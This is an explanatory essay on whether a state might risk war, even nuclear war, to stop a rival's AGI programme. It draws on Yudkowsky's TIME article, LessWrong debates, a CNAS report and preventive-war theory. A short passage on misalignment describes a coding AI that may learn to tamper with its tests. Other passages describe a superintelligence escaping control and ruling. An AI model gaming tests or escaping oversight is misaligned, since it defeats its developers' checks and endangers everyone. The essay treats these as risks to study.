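# Racing to AGI or attacking a rival's programme: the argument that misaligned superintelligence justifies risking war

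## The choice between racing and attacking

Some writers on AI and international security argue that a state may be right to attack a rival's AI programme, even at the risk of nuclear war. They believe the rival's work could produce an uncontrolled AI far more capable than any human, which they consider worse than the war. The debate centres on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as skilled people. It draws on older thinking about arms races, preventive war and nuclear deterrence.

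In the typical case, a government's intelligence chiefs report that a rival will have AGI within a year, while the government's own programme is perhaps two years away from it. Sanctions on chip supplies have slowed the rival's programme but not stopped it, and several rounds of talks have ended without a signed agreement. Both states have nuclear weapons.

The government has four options. It can race by moving money, chips and engineers into its own programme and perhaps cutting safety testing short. It can attack the rival's programme, through anything from covert sabotage to open military strikes. It can let the rival finish first and try to catch up afterwards. Or it can resume talks and seek an agreement.

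Those who would risk war argue that a state cannot accept second place, because the first state to reach AGI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. They also rule out an agreement, because talks have failed and a state about to grow much stronger cannot guarantee that it will keep its promises later (political scientists call this a commitment problem). That leaves racing and attacking. A state that is a year behind will probably lose a race, and a rushed programme could itself produce an AI that nobody controls. Proponents of this argument therefore favour attacking the rival's programme, or threatening to.

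Parts of this case have already entered policy planning. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, includes a phase in which one state is on the cusp of AGI. It recommends that the United States run a scenario exercise on when and how it might intervene to keep China from building AGI, and that it prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first.

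Beijing might make the same choice. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND, Karl Mueller describes a "fast follower" strategy in which Chinese leaders could let the Americans win, collect the results through espionage, and count on putting the technology to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private American company. The case for attack depends on second place being intolerable, and it is not obvious that either government would consider it so.

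### The basic terms

AGI has no agreed definition, but the working definition in this debate is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not AGI, because it can only play chess. A system would qualify if it could draft a contract, repair a payroll program and plan a laboratory experiment, each about as well as a professional, and also do most other kinds of mental work.

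Individual authors define AGI more or less strictly. CNAS requires human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require performance at least equal to that of the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. Mueller adds that AGI must be able to improve itself autonomously. These differences matter to the government in the case because a rival one year away from AI that can do varied office work poses a different threat from a rival one year away from a machine that designs its own successors, and an intelligence briefing could call both AGI. Rendall and colleagues also report disagreement about the date, with many people now expecting AGI within a decade and a few maintaining that it has already arrived.

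Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A hypothetical example is a system that does ten years of a national laboratory's research in a month and is equally far ahead of people in diplomacy, finance and engineering. Rendall and colleagues suggest that such a system might be as far above humans as humans are above frogs or fieldmice.

The path from AGI to superintelligence could be short, because an AGI could do AI research. Each generation of systems would help to build a better one, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production, which takes time. The argument for attack depends heavily on AGI leading quickly to superintelligence. An AGI that stayed at the level of a good professional would be a great asset to the rival, but few people would risk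 a nuclear war to prevent it.

An AI is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intend, and misaligned if it pursues something else. Misalignment arises partly because developers train AI by rewarding results that only approximate what they want. If a company rewards a coding system whenever its programs pass a set of tests, the system may learn to write good programs, or it may learn to tamper with the tests. A superintelligence with the wrong goal could do enormous harm without malice. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with someone who runs a hydroelectric project and floods an anthill without hating ants. Alignment also does not make the goals good, since an AI that faithfully serves one government may still harm everyone else.

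In military usage, a *preemptive* attack hits an enemy that seems about to strike. The usual example is Israel's air assault on Egypt in June 1967, when Egyptian troops had massed in Sinai, though historians dispute how close an Egyptian attack was. A *preventive* attack aims at a danger that may arise later. In 1981, for example, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, although Iraq had no nuclear weapon at the time. An attack on an unfinished AI programme would be preventive in this sense, because the rival has no strike under way.

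Mueller describes preventive war as choosing to fight now because fighting later looks worse. He uses "preventive attack" more broadly, to include cyberattacks, sabotage and coercive threats as well. The risk of nuclear war differs greatly between these kinds of attack. Mueller is certain that some attacks are too limited or too ambiguous to carry much danger of a nuclear response, but nobody is likely to know beforehand exactly where that threshold lies.

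Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat works only if the weapons behind it would survive, so nuclear states seek a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Missile submarines are the clearest example. An enemy could destroy all of a country's silos and airfields and still lose its own cities to submarines it never found. If two states both have this capability, neither can disarm the other, and any serious fight between them could destroy both.

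### Three outcomes that "losing the race" runs together

A race to AGI could produce a superintelligence aligned to one's own state, to the rival, or to nobody, but people who talk of winning or losing the race tend not to distinguish these three results.

An AI aligned to the state that builds it does what that state's leaders or developers intend, which may or may not benefit its citizens. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States as well as protect the country from dictators abroad.

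If the AI is aligned to the rival, the danger is domination by the rival. Depending on what the rival wants, this could range from a loss of influence to permanent subjection. People would still be in charge, though, and the rival's own population might benefit. A war to prevent this outcome would resemble earlier wars over the balance of power.

If an AI is aligned to nobody, it makes no difference whether a rival or one's own state builds it, because the leaders of both lose control along with everyone else. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could replace international anarchy with a hierarchy under its own rule, whereas a superintelligence that escaped control "might itself become the hierarch". They treat this loss of control as a separate danger from the two familiar risks of an arms race, which are being overtaken and stumbling into war.

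The claim that nuclear war could be the lesser evil rests mainly on the risk of an AI aligned to nobody, because that is the outcome that could mean human extinction. But governments may well be driven instead by the fear that a rival's AI will work exactly as the rival intends.

Racing and attacking affect the risk of misalignment differently. Suppose, for illustration, that any superintelligence built in the next few years has a 20% chance of being misaligned, whoever builds it. Winning the race would not change that chance and would only determine who benefits if the AI is aligned. Stopping the rival by force could lower the chance, but only if somebody used the extra time to make AI safer and the attacker did not build the same system itself. The two governments compete over whose aligned AI comes first, but both have an interest in avoiding an AI aligned to neither.

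### The United States and China in late 2026

The United States and China lead the world in AI, with the United States ahead. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that on 8 December 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places on the index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, came twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap between the two countries' best models had been 4 points.

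Some of that widening may come from a change in the test. The current version of the index gives 60% of its weight to unpublished questions and 55% to complex, multi-step tasks, and Chinese models have shown weaknesses on it in scientific research and software engineering. But American models have also been improving faster. In little more than a month, the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

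Estimates of how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones have varied during the year. In the spring, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put China's DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. By July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that a Chinese model from June roughly equalled an OpenAI model from the previous December, a lag of six months.

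When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, it finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in one widely watched ranking. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. Government tests soon showed that Kimi K3 trailed in hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it got on average to step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the strongest American models got to 28.5. In October, the state newspaper China Daily still put the overall gap at around 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that China's lag could reach nine months.

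The measured gap between leading models depends heavily on the test. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, slightly above Opus 4.8. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, it scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Tests like the mathematics set are now too easy to separate the leaders. If public evidence on released models leaves this much room for disagreement, a spy agency's estimate that a rival is "a year from AGI" should carry wide error bars.

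The gap in computing power is larger. The research group Epoch AI compares the American chip designer Nvidia with Huawei, its main Chinese competitor. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times Huawei's supply of usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and Epoch AI expects that advantage to shrink to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

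Those ratios overstate the gap between the two countries' laboratories, because Chinese developers do not rely on Huawei alone. Chan (2026) told Congress in April, in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, that domestic chips made up only about 41% of the Chinese market in 2025, and that Chinese laboratories probably also use smuggled chips and computing power abroad. The spending gap is still very wide. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

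Some of China's AI progress also comes from the United States. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they obtain through smuggling, espionage and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They prefer to ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. If much of China's progress depends on what it obtains in these ways, faster American development also speeds up China's.

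On these figures, the trailing government in the opening case looks more like Beijing than Washington. American authors often describe the United States as the country that might have to intervene, as CNAS does in its proposed exercise, but Chinese leaders could apply the same reasoning to American data centres. Mueller considers attacks in both directions.

It is also doubtful that Beijing is aiming at AGI. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, research and government services, although companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about AGI. CNAS is more guarded, finding that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley, "at least not yet". Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, see no clear sign in China's public words or conduct that it is trying to beat the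 United States to superintelligence. They add that China may feel compelled to race if the belief that a race is under way takes hold.

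## Who has argued for accepting a risk of war, and why

Two different fears lead people to accept a risk of war over AI. Some people expect a rival state to control its AGI and use it against other states, so they would fight for their own state's survival or independence. Others think that a superintelligence built by anybody in the near future would probably kill everybody, so they consider stopping it more important than avoiding war. We can call these the rivalry argument and the extinction argument.

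The rivalry argument and the extinction argument could both lead to an attack on the same data centre, but they differ on which data centres are targets. On the rivalry argument, only an adversary's programme is a threat, so a government in Washington that feared Chinese AGI would have no reason to strike a British laboratory doing identical work. On the extinction argument, a laboratory owned by an ally or a domestic company is as dangerous as an enemy's.

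The two arguments also differ on what the attacker should do with its own programme. A government that fears its rival has good reason to speed up its own work once the rival's has stopped, and it succeeds if it reaches AGI first and keeps control of it. If the danger is extinction, a state that bombs its rival and carries on building has not removed the danger, because finishing the work would kill people whichever state did it. One test of which argument a government believes is whether it has halted its own largest training runs.

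The same evidence can also affect the two arguments differently. If researchers found a way to make any AI reliably obey its developers, the extinction argument would no longer hold, but the rivalry argument would become stronger, because the rival's AGI would then reliably do what the rival wanted.

*Please Don't Win the AI Race*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains the rivalry argument in a pure form. It describes a scenario in which nuclear war seems better than letting the nation fall into "the grips of totalitarian AI". Its author thinks the real world is probably several years from such a crisis but heading towards it.

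*Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, proposes a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" to help the "Free World" both win the AGI race and avert the existential risks that remain for any winner. But if those risks remain for any winner, winning would not help unless the Free World were likely to handle a superintelligence more safely than its rivals.

### Yudkowsky's article in TIME

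The extinction argument starts from the prediction that building superhuman AI "anytime soon would be a death sentence" if developers use anything like today's methods and understanding. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, made this prediction on the podcast Clearer Thinking. MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, made the best-known policy proposal based on it in an article for TIME in March 2023.

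An open letter had just called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky replied that six months was far too short. He thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years, and that if the first attempt failed, nobody would be left alive to try again.

He therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of graphics processors (GPUs) that train the most powerful models. They would cap the computing power that anyone could use for training, lower the cap as algorithms improved, and track every GPU sold. Yudkowsky was willing to consider an exemption for AI trained only on problems in biology, but he would drop it if it complicated matters. (MIRI researchers have since drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence.)

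The risk of war comes from enforcing the moratorium. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, Yudkowsky wanted governments to fear a breach of the moratorium more than a shooting conflict, and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to make it explicit that preventing extinction by AI was "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". He wrote that allied nuclear states should be willing to "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

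Yudkowsky rejected the rivalry argument and wanted it to be clear that anyone talking of arms races was a fool. He wrote that if the moratorium began in the United States, China would need to see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage.

Some journalists thought Eliezer Yudkowsky was proposing nuclear threats. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that refused to stop their research.

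Yudkowsky answered such readings on Twitter, where he clarified that he had meant conventional strikes. He argued that if a country outside the agreement is building a datacenter that might kill everyone on Earth, the allies should be ready to destroy it, even if that country has nuclear weapons and threatens to retaliate with them. The nuclear risk he would accept is that the country carries out its threat. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

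Yudkowsky's example was a coalition of Britain, the United States and China facing a Russian GPU farm. Russia promises nuclear retaliation for any attack on the site, and the allies have decided they would attack anyway. He argued that the allies must make their decision clear well in advance, because otherwise Russia might go ahead, believing they would back down. This would be true even if the allies were wrong about the danger, since Russia needs to predict what they will do, whatever their reasons.

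Yudkowsky conceded that most treaties bind only the states that sign them, and that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to threaten to strike a state outside it. He cited Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor as a precedent, but it covers only part of the proposal, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. He did not expect any government to adopt his plan, and he expected everyone to die.

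The clarification refutes VICE's claim about nuclear threats. Its headline claim that Yudkowsky preferred nuclear war to advanced AI is harder to dismiss, because the article does rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. When somebody on Twitter asked him how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he replied that there should be enough survivors to form a viable reproductive population, with room to spare and a sustainable food supply. He later deleted the tweet because he worried that some people would take it as support for a nuclear first strike.

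### The debate on LessWrong

Yudkowsky's article set off a long argument on LessWrong, a discussion forum that he founded. In *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) tried to explain why so many people had misread Yudkowsky. He argued that philosophers are used to judging a claim in isolation and can say that one outcome is worse than another without recommending anything. In politics, listeners expect a speaker to deal with a claim's implications, so "extinction is worse than a nuclear war" sounds like a proposal to start one.

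Ngo added that a person can sincerely believe a war is the lesser evil and still refuse to start it. They may accept a moral rule against starting wars, or worry that endorsing one war makes others more likely. People may also have given a leader the power to start a war only because they trusted the leader not to use it.

Ngo also described what he called an epistemic prisoner's dilemma, in which people who disagree about the facts all act on their own beliefs and leave everybody worse off. For example, one government might be certain that AGI means extinction, and another equally certain that AGI is its only protection against conquest. If they fight, both may do worse by their own standards than if they had held back. Ngo's list leaves the extinction argument incomplete, because even a reader who agrees that extinction is worse than nuclear war needs further reasons to conclude that a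 state should attack.

Much of the exchange under Ngo's post was about certainty. One commenter wrote that if AGI means certain extinction, accepting nuclear devastation to prevent it is right. The commenter also thought that a single strike on a data centre would bring only a risk of nuclear war, because Russia had hinted at nuclear escalation over Western help for Ukraine and then tolerated the help. That comparison is weak, because a strike on a data centre would hit the nuclear state's own territory.

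A critic accepted the conditional argument but called absolute certainty "extremely far from called for". The critic wrote that confident predictions about technology have a poor record and that MIRI had never published a formal case for its predictions. Another participant replied that nobody needs certainty, because the choice is between a risk from AGI and a risk of nuclear war. That is a fair defence of the TIME article, which refers only to "some risk". The critic answered that in the deleted tweet Yudkowsky had accepted the devastation itself rather than a risk of it.

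The commenter who had defended the trade-off then argued more narrowly that near-certainty might be reasonable about AGI developed recklessly, even if not about AGI in general, just as a person juggling smallpox vials in a crowded square is more alarming than one handling them in a high-security laboratory. The critic replied that scientists have a well-tested theory of how pathogens behave but nothing comparable for superintelligence, only essays, a few technical papers and experiments on much weaker systems. AI has improved greatly since 2023, but this objection still applies because nobody has yet been able to test a superintelligence.

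Some participants compared Yudkowsky's position with ordinary nuclear deterrence. One argued that nuclear powers already commit to devastating retaliation to stop an enemy from winning, which is hardly less insane than what Yudkowsky proposed. The critic distinguished between committing to a terrible act to make a threat credible and preferring that act to the alternative. Someone replied by asking how credible such a commitment would be if whoever made it admitted to preferring the alternative. A state that wants its threat to work may therefore have to convince others, and perhaps itself, that it would rather go to war.

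Another objection was that Yudkowsky's treaty would make producing GPUs enough to start a war, a harsher consequence than almost any existing treaty carries. One reader said that international law already treats counterfeiting another country's currency as an act of war. Another replied that nobody had bombed North Korea for forging dollars. A state with grounds for force may still choose sanctions or do nothing.

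States might go to war over AGI even if they weren't certain it would cause extinction. The commenter with the smallpox analogy added a rivalry argument, that states might see ordinary AGI as a major threat because exclusive control of unlimited mental labour would make its owner ruler of the world by default. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a LessWrong post from April 2023, makes a similar argument. It turns from the difficulty of alignment to how AGI looks to the average person, and concludes that deploying AGI is an act of aggression.

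LessWrong readers had discussed military options before the TIME article. *What would we do if alignment were futile?*, a post written before ChatGPT's release, asks what should follow if Yudkowsky's pessimism is correct. Its author no longer endorses it. The post first suggests raising spending on alignment research from a guessed $100 million a year to $2 billion. If progress grows with the square root of spending, 20 times the money would produce about 4.5 times the progress, so five years of research would achieve as much as 22 years at the original rate.

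The author then lists five ways to slow AGI down, beginning with trying to persuade OpenAI. Only the last, a US commitment to use "the full range of diplomatic, economic, and military action" against violators of AGI research norms, includes military force. The author models this on US policy against the spread of nuclear weapons, which ranges from sanctions to war.

One reply to that post used stronger language. The commenter wrote that if any AI would destroy the world, the answer would be a "preemptive Butlerian Jihad", after the revolt against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. But the proposal itself was for disarmament by agreement. NATO and China would together shut down major chip factories and dismantle every computing facility that could train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Governments would also confiscate game consoles and powerful graphics cards. The commenter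 thought that governments would never agree to this.

Another reader of the post objected that export controls would backfire by convincing competitors that AGI was feasible and encouraging them to hurry at the expense of safety. An attack would send the same signal much more strongly.

In another LessWrong thread, a commenter argued that AGI could be far more powerful than nuclear weapons because it could end the nuclear stalemate. They said a country with AGI and robot factories could build bunkers for its whole population and enough cheap missile interceptors to stop an attack. Someone else pointed out that if military planners believed this, nuclear states without AGI would have a strong incentive to strike before their deterrent became worthless.

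The first commenter doubted that a state would strike first, because it would probably lose all its major cities. A state that waited would be at its adversary's mercy, but the adversary might never attack and might settle for favourable treaties, so waiting looked better. Another participant was not convinced, and considered a nuclear threat against anyone building superintelligence completely reasonable if the superintelligence would be worse than the nuclear attack. That goes beyond Yudkowsky, who had ruled out the first use of nuclear weapons.

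The sceptic in that thread wanted hard evidence before anyone made such threats, and suggested building many superintelligent systems and testing them in secure facilities. Anyone who accepts the extinction argument would have to reject this, because the tests would create the danger. The two sides could therefore agree that evidence should decide the matter and still disagree about how to collect it.

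### The CNAS report and its reception

The most prominent recent version of the rivalry argument is the report on superpowers and AGI that CNAS published on 27 August 2026. Its author, Jacob Stokes, was a national security official in the Obama administration. He thinks AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China in five ways: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, political effects and loss of control over an AI.

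Stokes also doubts that AGI would automatically make its owner dominant. The state that had it would still need to turn it into wealth and power at a reasonable cost, which might sometimes be impossible. This weakens the case for attack, since it means a rival could reach AGI first without gaining control of everyone else.

On intervention, Stokes recommends a scenario exercise, a common tool in defence planning. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe a series that RAND has run on AGI. Participants receive a scenario involving an acute crisis for American security or the economy, and a simulated National Security Advisor guides them in working out its implications. An exercise commits a government to nothing, and participants in the one Stokes proposes could conclude that no intervention is worth the risk. Still, his wording covers when and how to intervene but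 leaves out whether to do so at all.

The body of the report discusses force more directly. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes passages on what a state that has fallen behind might do. It could sabotage the leader's AGI by infiltration or cyberattack, and Stokes thinks that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". A separate proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, would build a system of deterrence on the threat of sabotage. Stokes also considers military strikes on Chinese data centres. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, published on the French technology site Developpez.com, reports that he calls them the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

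At an online event on 3 September, Stokes suggested that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other bodies start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. He had in mind a sudden Chinese breakthrough, perhaps through the country's strength in robotics. The Chinese-language site 华侨网 reported his remarks in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026).

Stokes wanted officials to prepare for the possibility of bombing China's AGI data centres and to identify the evidence that would justify it, but he did not recommend doing so. Press coverage turned this option into a recommendation. Wilkins, writing for the technology site Futurism, put "consider" in the headline but opened the article with a sarcastic summary of the plan as "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens". The headline of WinFuture's German article *Irrer Vorschlag* ("mad proposal", 2026)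 said that the United States should bomb the data centres. 华侨网 noted that a think-tank report is not American policy, but argued that open discussion of such strikes still poisons the atmosphere.

The main American objection came from William Hartung, who analyses arms policy at the Project on Government Oversight, a non-profit. 华侨网 quotes him as warning that any strike on Chinese data centres would risk a shooting war between two nuclear powers, with tragic consequences for everyone. He considered it extremely reckless to attack data centres because of how China might or might not use them in the future. This uncertainty about future use is a serious problem for the rivalry argument. The same data centre can be used to train an AGI or run a bank's software, and even an attacker who correctly identified an AGI project there would not know what Beijing meant to do with the result.

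Hu Xijin, the former editor of the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, replied more sharply, writing as a private citizen. Hu (2026), in *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标*, argued that China should treat such a strike as a declaration of war and retaliate without hesitation. The targets would include American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific region, as well as sites in the United States, which he suggested hitting with intercontinental missiles carrying conventional warheads. The Americans would have trouble telling these from nuclear missiles until they landed, so a reply that Hu regards as conventional could start a nuclear war.

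Hu warned his readers not to dismiss Stokes as an eccentric, because people in Washington move between think tanks and government and Stokes might one day return to office. Hu also claimed that the United States had already used military force to change Venezuela's policy towards China, and political pressure to take canal ports in Panama away from a Hong Kong company. He believed the United States might attack China if such methods failed to hold it back and Washington thought it would not retaliate. He therefore wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible, ahead of the Pentagon's forecast that it would pass that number by 2030.

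Hu says he wants to prevent a war, and that firmness and preparation make one less likely. Yudkowsky gave much the same reason for announcing red lines in advance. But under Yudkowsky's plan, Beijing could avoid attack by accepting limits that also bind Washington. Stokes recommends talks with China about AGI, but none of the CNAS report's recommendations would halt the American programme. If China stopped its own work under threat, it would still face the American AGI it feared.

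## Preventive war and the fear of falling behind

An American promise to use AGI gently would face the commitment problem, which political scientists have studied for decades, mainly to explain why states that expect to decline sometimes attack rising ones. Their theory is the best support for the rivalry argument, but it also shows how much has to be true before an attack makes sense.

### Why war is a puzzle

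Even the winner of a war loses something. If two governments could foresee how a war would end, they could agree on the same result beforehand and keep the lives, cities and money that they would have lost in the fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats this as the central problem for anyone who wants to explain war without assuming that leaders are irrational or that they make other people suffer the losses. Such an explanation has to show why a state couldn't do better through a deal, even if it expected to gain more from war than it would lose.

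Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1 to each. A would win a war with probability 0.7, and fighting would do 0.1 worth of damage to each side. A can expect 0.6 from a war (0.7 minus 0.1) and B can expect 0.2 (0.3 minus 0.1). That adds up to 0.8, so the war wastes 0.2. Any division that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 is at least as good for both as fighting, and greater damage would widen that range.

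Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational states might still fail to reach such a deal. One is that governments have private information about their strength, which they have reason to hide or exaggerate. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and revealing the war plan would have ruined it. Secret AI programmes could cause the same problem. As Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so two rival governments could each conclude that they would win.

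Fearon's other reason is the commitment problem, which he considers the real cause of preventive war between rational states. A rising state doesn't want to be attacked while it is weak, so it should be willing to offer concessions now and promise more later. But its rival can't make it keep that promise once it is dominant.

Some disputes are also over things that seem impossible to divide, such as a throne. Fearon thought this a weaker explanation for war, because states can usually trade one issue against another or even draw lots. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that these disputes are really commitment problems too, since drawing lots only works if the loser accepts the result. He also traced preventive war and preemptive attack to a common mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can make concessions each year that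 make up for its rival's loss that year. But if power shifts very suddenly, as it would in an intelligence explosion, everything the rising state can concede today may be too little.

### A worked example

Adding a second period to the example shows how this happens. Let A be the declining state, and let the prize be worth 1 in each period, today and tomorrow. A war permanently decides who owns the prize. A would win a war today with probability p1, but a war tomorrow with only a lower probability, p2. War reduces A's payoff by cA and B's by cB, and both states care about tomorrow as much as today.

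If A attacks today, it can expect 2p1 − cA, which is two periods of the prize multiplied by A's chance of winning, minus the cost of the war.

If A waits, the most B can offer for peace today is the whole prize, which is worth 1 to A. Tomorrow B will be stronger and could expect 1 − p2 − cB from fighting. It won't accept less than that in a deal, so at most p2 + cB is left for A. Over both periods, the most A can get from peace is therefore 1 + p2 + cB.

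War therefore pays for A if 2p1 − cA is greater than 1 + p2 + cB. The same condition can be written as

p1 − p2 > (1 − p1) + cA + cB.

A's chance of winning has to fall by more than the combined costs of war plus 1 − p1, the extra amount B can hand over today to make up for A's weaker position tomorrow.

Now let p1 be 0.7 and both costs 0.1. If A's chance of winning would drop to 0.1, war is worth 1.3 to A and peace at most 1.2, so A attacks. If it would drop only to 0.3, peace can be worth as much as 1.4, which leaves room for a deal. A attacks if its chance would drop below 0.2.

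Even when A attacks, both states would prefer a deal in which B gives A 0.7 of the prize in each period. A would receive 1.4 instead of the 1.3 it expects from war, and B would receive 0.6 instead of 0.5. But A expects B to break the deal tomorrow, when fighting would give B an expected 0.8 instead of 0.3, so A attacks today.

The example also requires A to be strong already. With these costs, A would need a better than 60% chance of winning today, even if it would have no chance tomorrow. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that the loser of an AI race should attack. A state that is behind in AI and no stronger than its rival in other ways would do better to accept whatever deal it can get.

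Nuclear weapons change the result by raising the cost of war. If cA is 1 instead of 0.1, war costs A as much as the prize is worth for a whole period. War today is then worth only 0.4 to A, while peace can still be worth 1.2. At that cost, no shift in power is big enough to make A prefer war. Even if A were certain to win today and certain to lose tomorrow, war would be worth 1 and peace up to 1.1. But A's reluctance to fight weakens its bargaining position, because B only has to offer it 0.4 in total to keep the peace.

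Even a small chance of retaliation could deter an attacker. Suppose retaliation would do A damage worth 10, or ten times the value of the prize in one period. In the case where A attacks, war is worthwhile only if the expected damage to A stays below 0.2, and ordinary fighting already accounts for 0.1. That leaves 0.1, so A could accept at most a 1% chance of retaliation.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a similar formula for a nuclear first strike. Let π be the chance of destroying all the enemy's weapons, I the attacker's loss from the strike itself and D the damage if the enemy retaliates. A strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least (I + (1 − π)D) / π. If I is 0.1 and D is 10, the prize must be worth about 1.2 when the chance of success is 90%, and 10.2 when it is 50%. In the paper's model of an AGI race, by contrast, the size of the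 possible disaster does not affect the decision to deploy, because waiting would not make the disaster less likely. Fear of disaster could therefore deter a government from attacking but not from racing.

An AI that obeys nobody would threaten both states, whereas everything above concerns a prize that one can take from the other. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, added shared risks such as misalignment to a game-theoretic model of the race and found that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

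### Doubt about whether the shift will come

Unlike State A in the example, which knows exactly how far its position will fall, a government watching a rival's AI programme doesn't know whether its position will fall at all. Let q be the probability that the shift happens, and suppose that otherwise A's chance of winning stays at p1. The most that A can expect from peace is now 1 + q·p2 + (1 − q)·p1 + cB. With the original costs and p2 at 0.1, that comes to 1.8 − 0.6q. War is still worth 1.3, so A does better by attacking only if it is more than about 83% sure that the shift is coming.

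| Case (p1 = 0.7, cB = 0.1) | War today | Most that peace can give |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning falls to 0.1, cA = 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Chance of winning falls to 0.3, cA = 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Chance of winning falls to 0.1, cA = 1 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 50% chance that it falls to 0.1, cA = 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

It is hard to be 83% sure of a conclusion that depends on several uncertain claims. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) list three claims that an adversary of the United States might doubt: that AI can give any state a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would use one to threaten the adversary's survival. If a government was 90% sure of the first claim, 90% sure of the second given the first, and 90% sure of the third given both, it would be only 73% sure of all three.

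Doubt can also cause wars. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued that the most dangerous shifts in power usually come from a state's own decision to arm. The threat of an attack may deter a state from arming if its enemy would be able to see it doing so. An enemy that can't see what the state is doing may attack on suspicion, as the United States did in 2003 over Iraqi weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. AI is similarly hard to observe, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show what the models inside it can do. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* says that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks while the danger remains vague.

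### The RAND study

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND study, is the most direct attempt to apply this theory to AGI. It covers four variables: the kind of power shift a state expects, how well different preventive strategies would work, how much the state would lose by using them, and whether it thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes extreme demands that a stronger rival makes without going to war.

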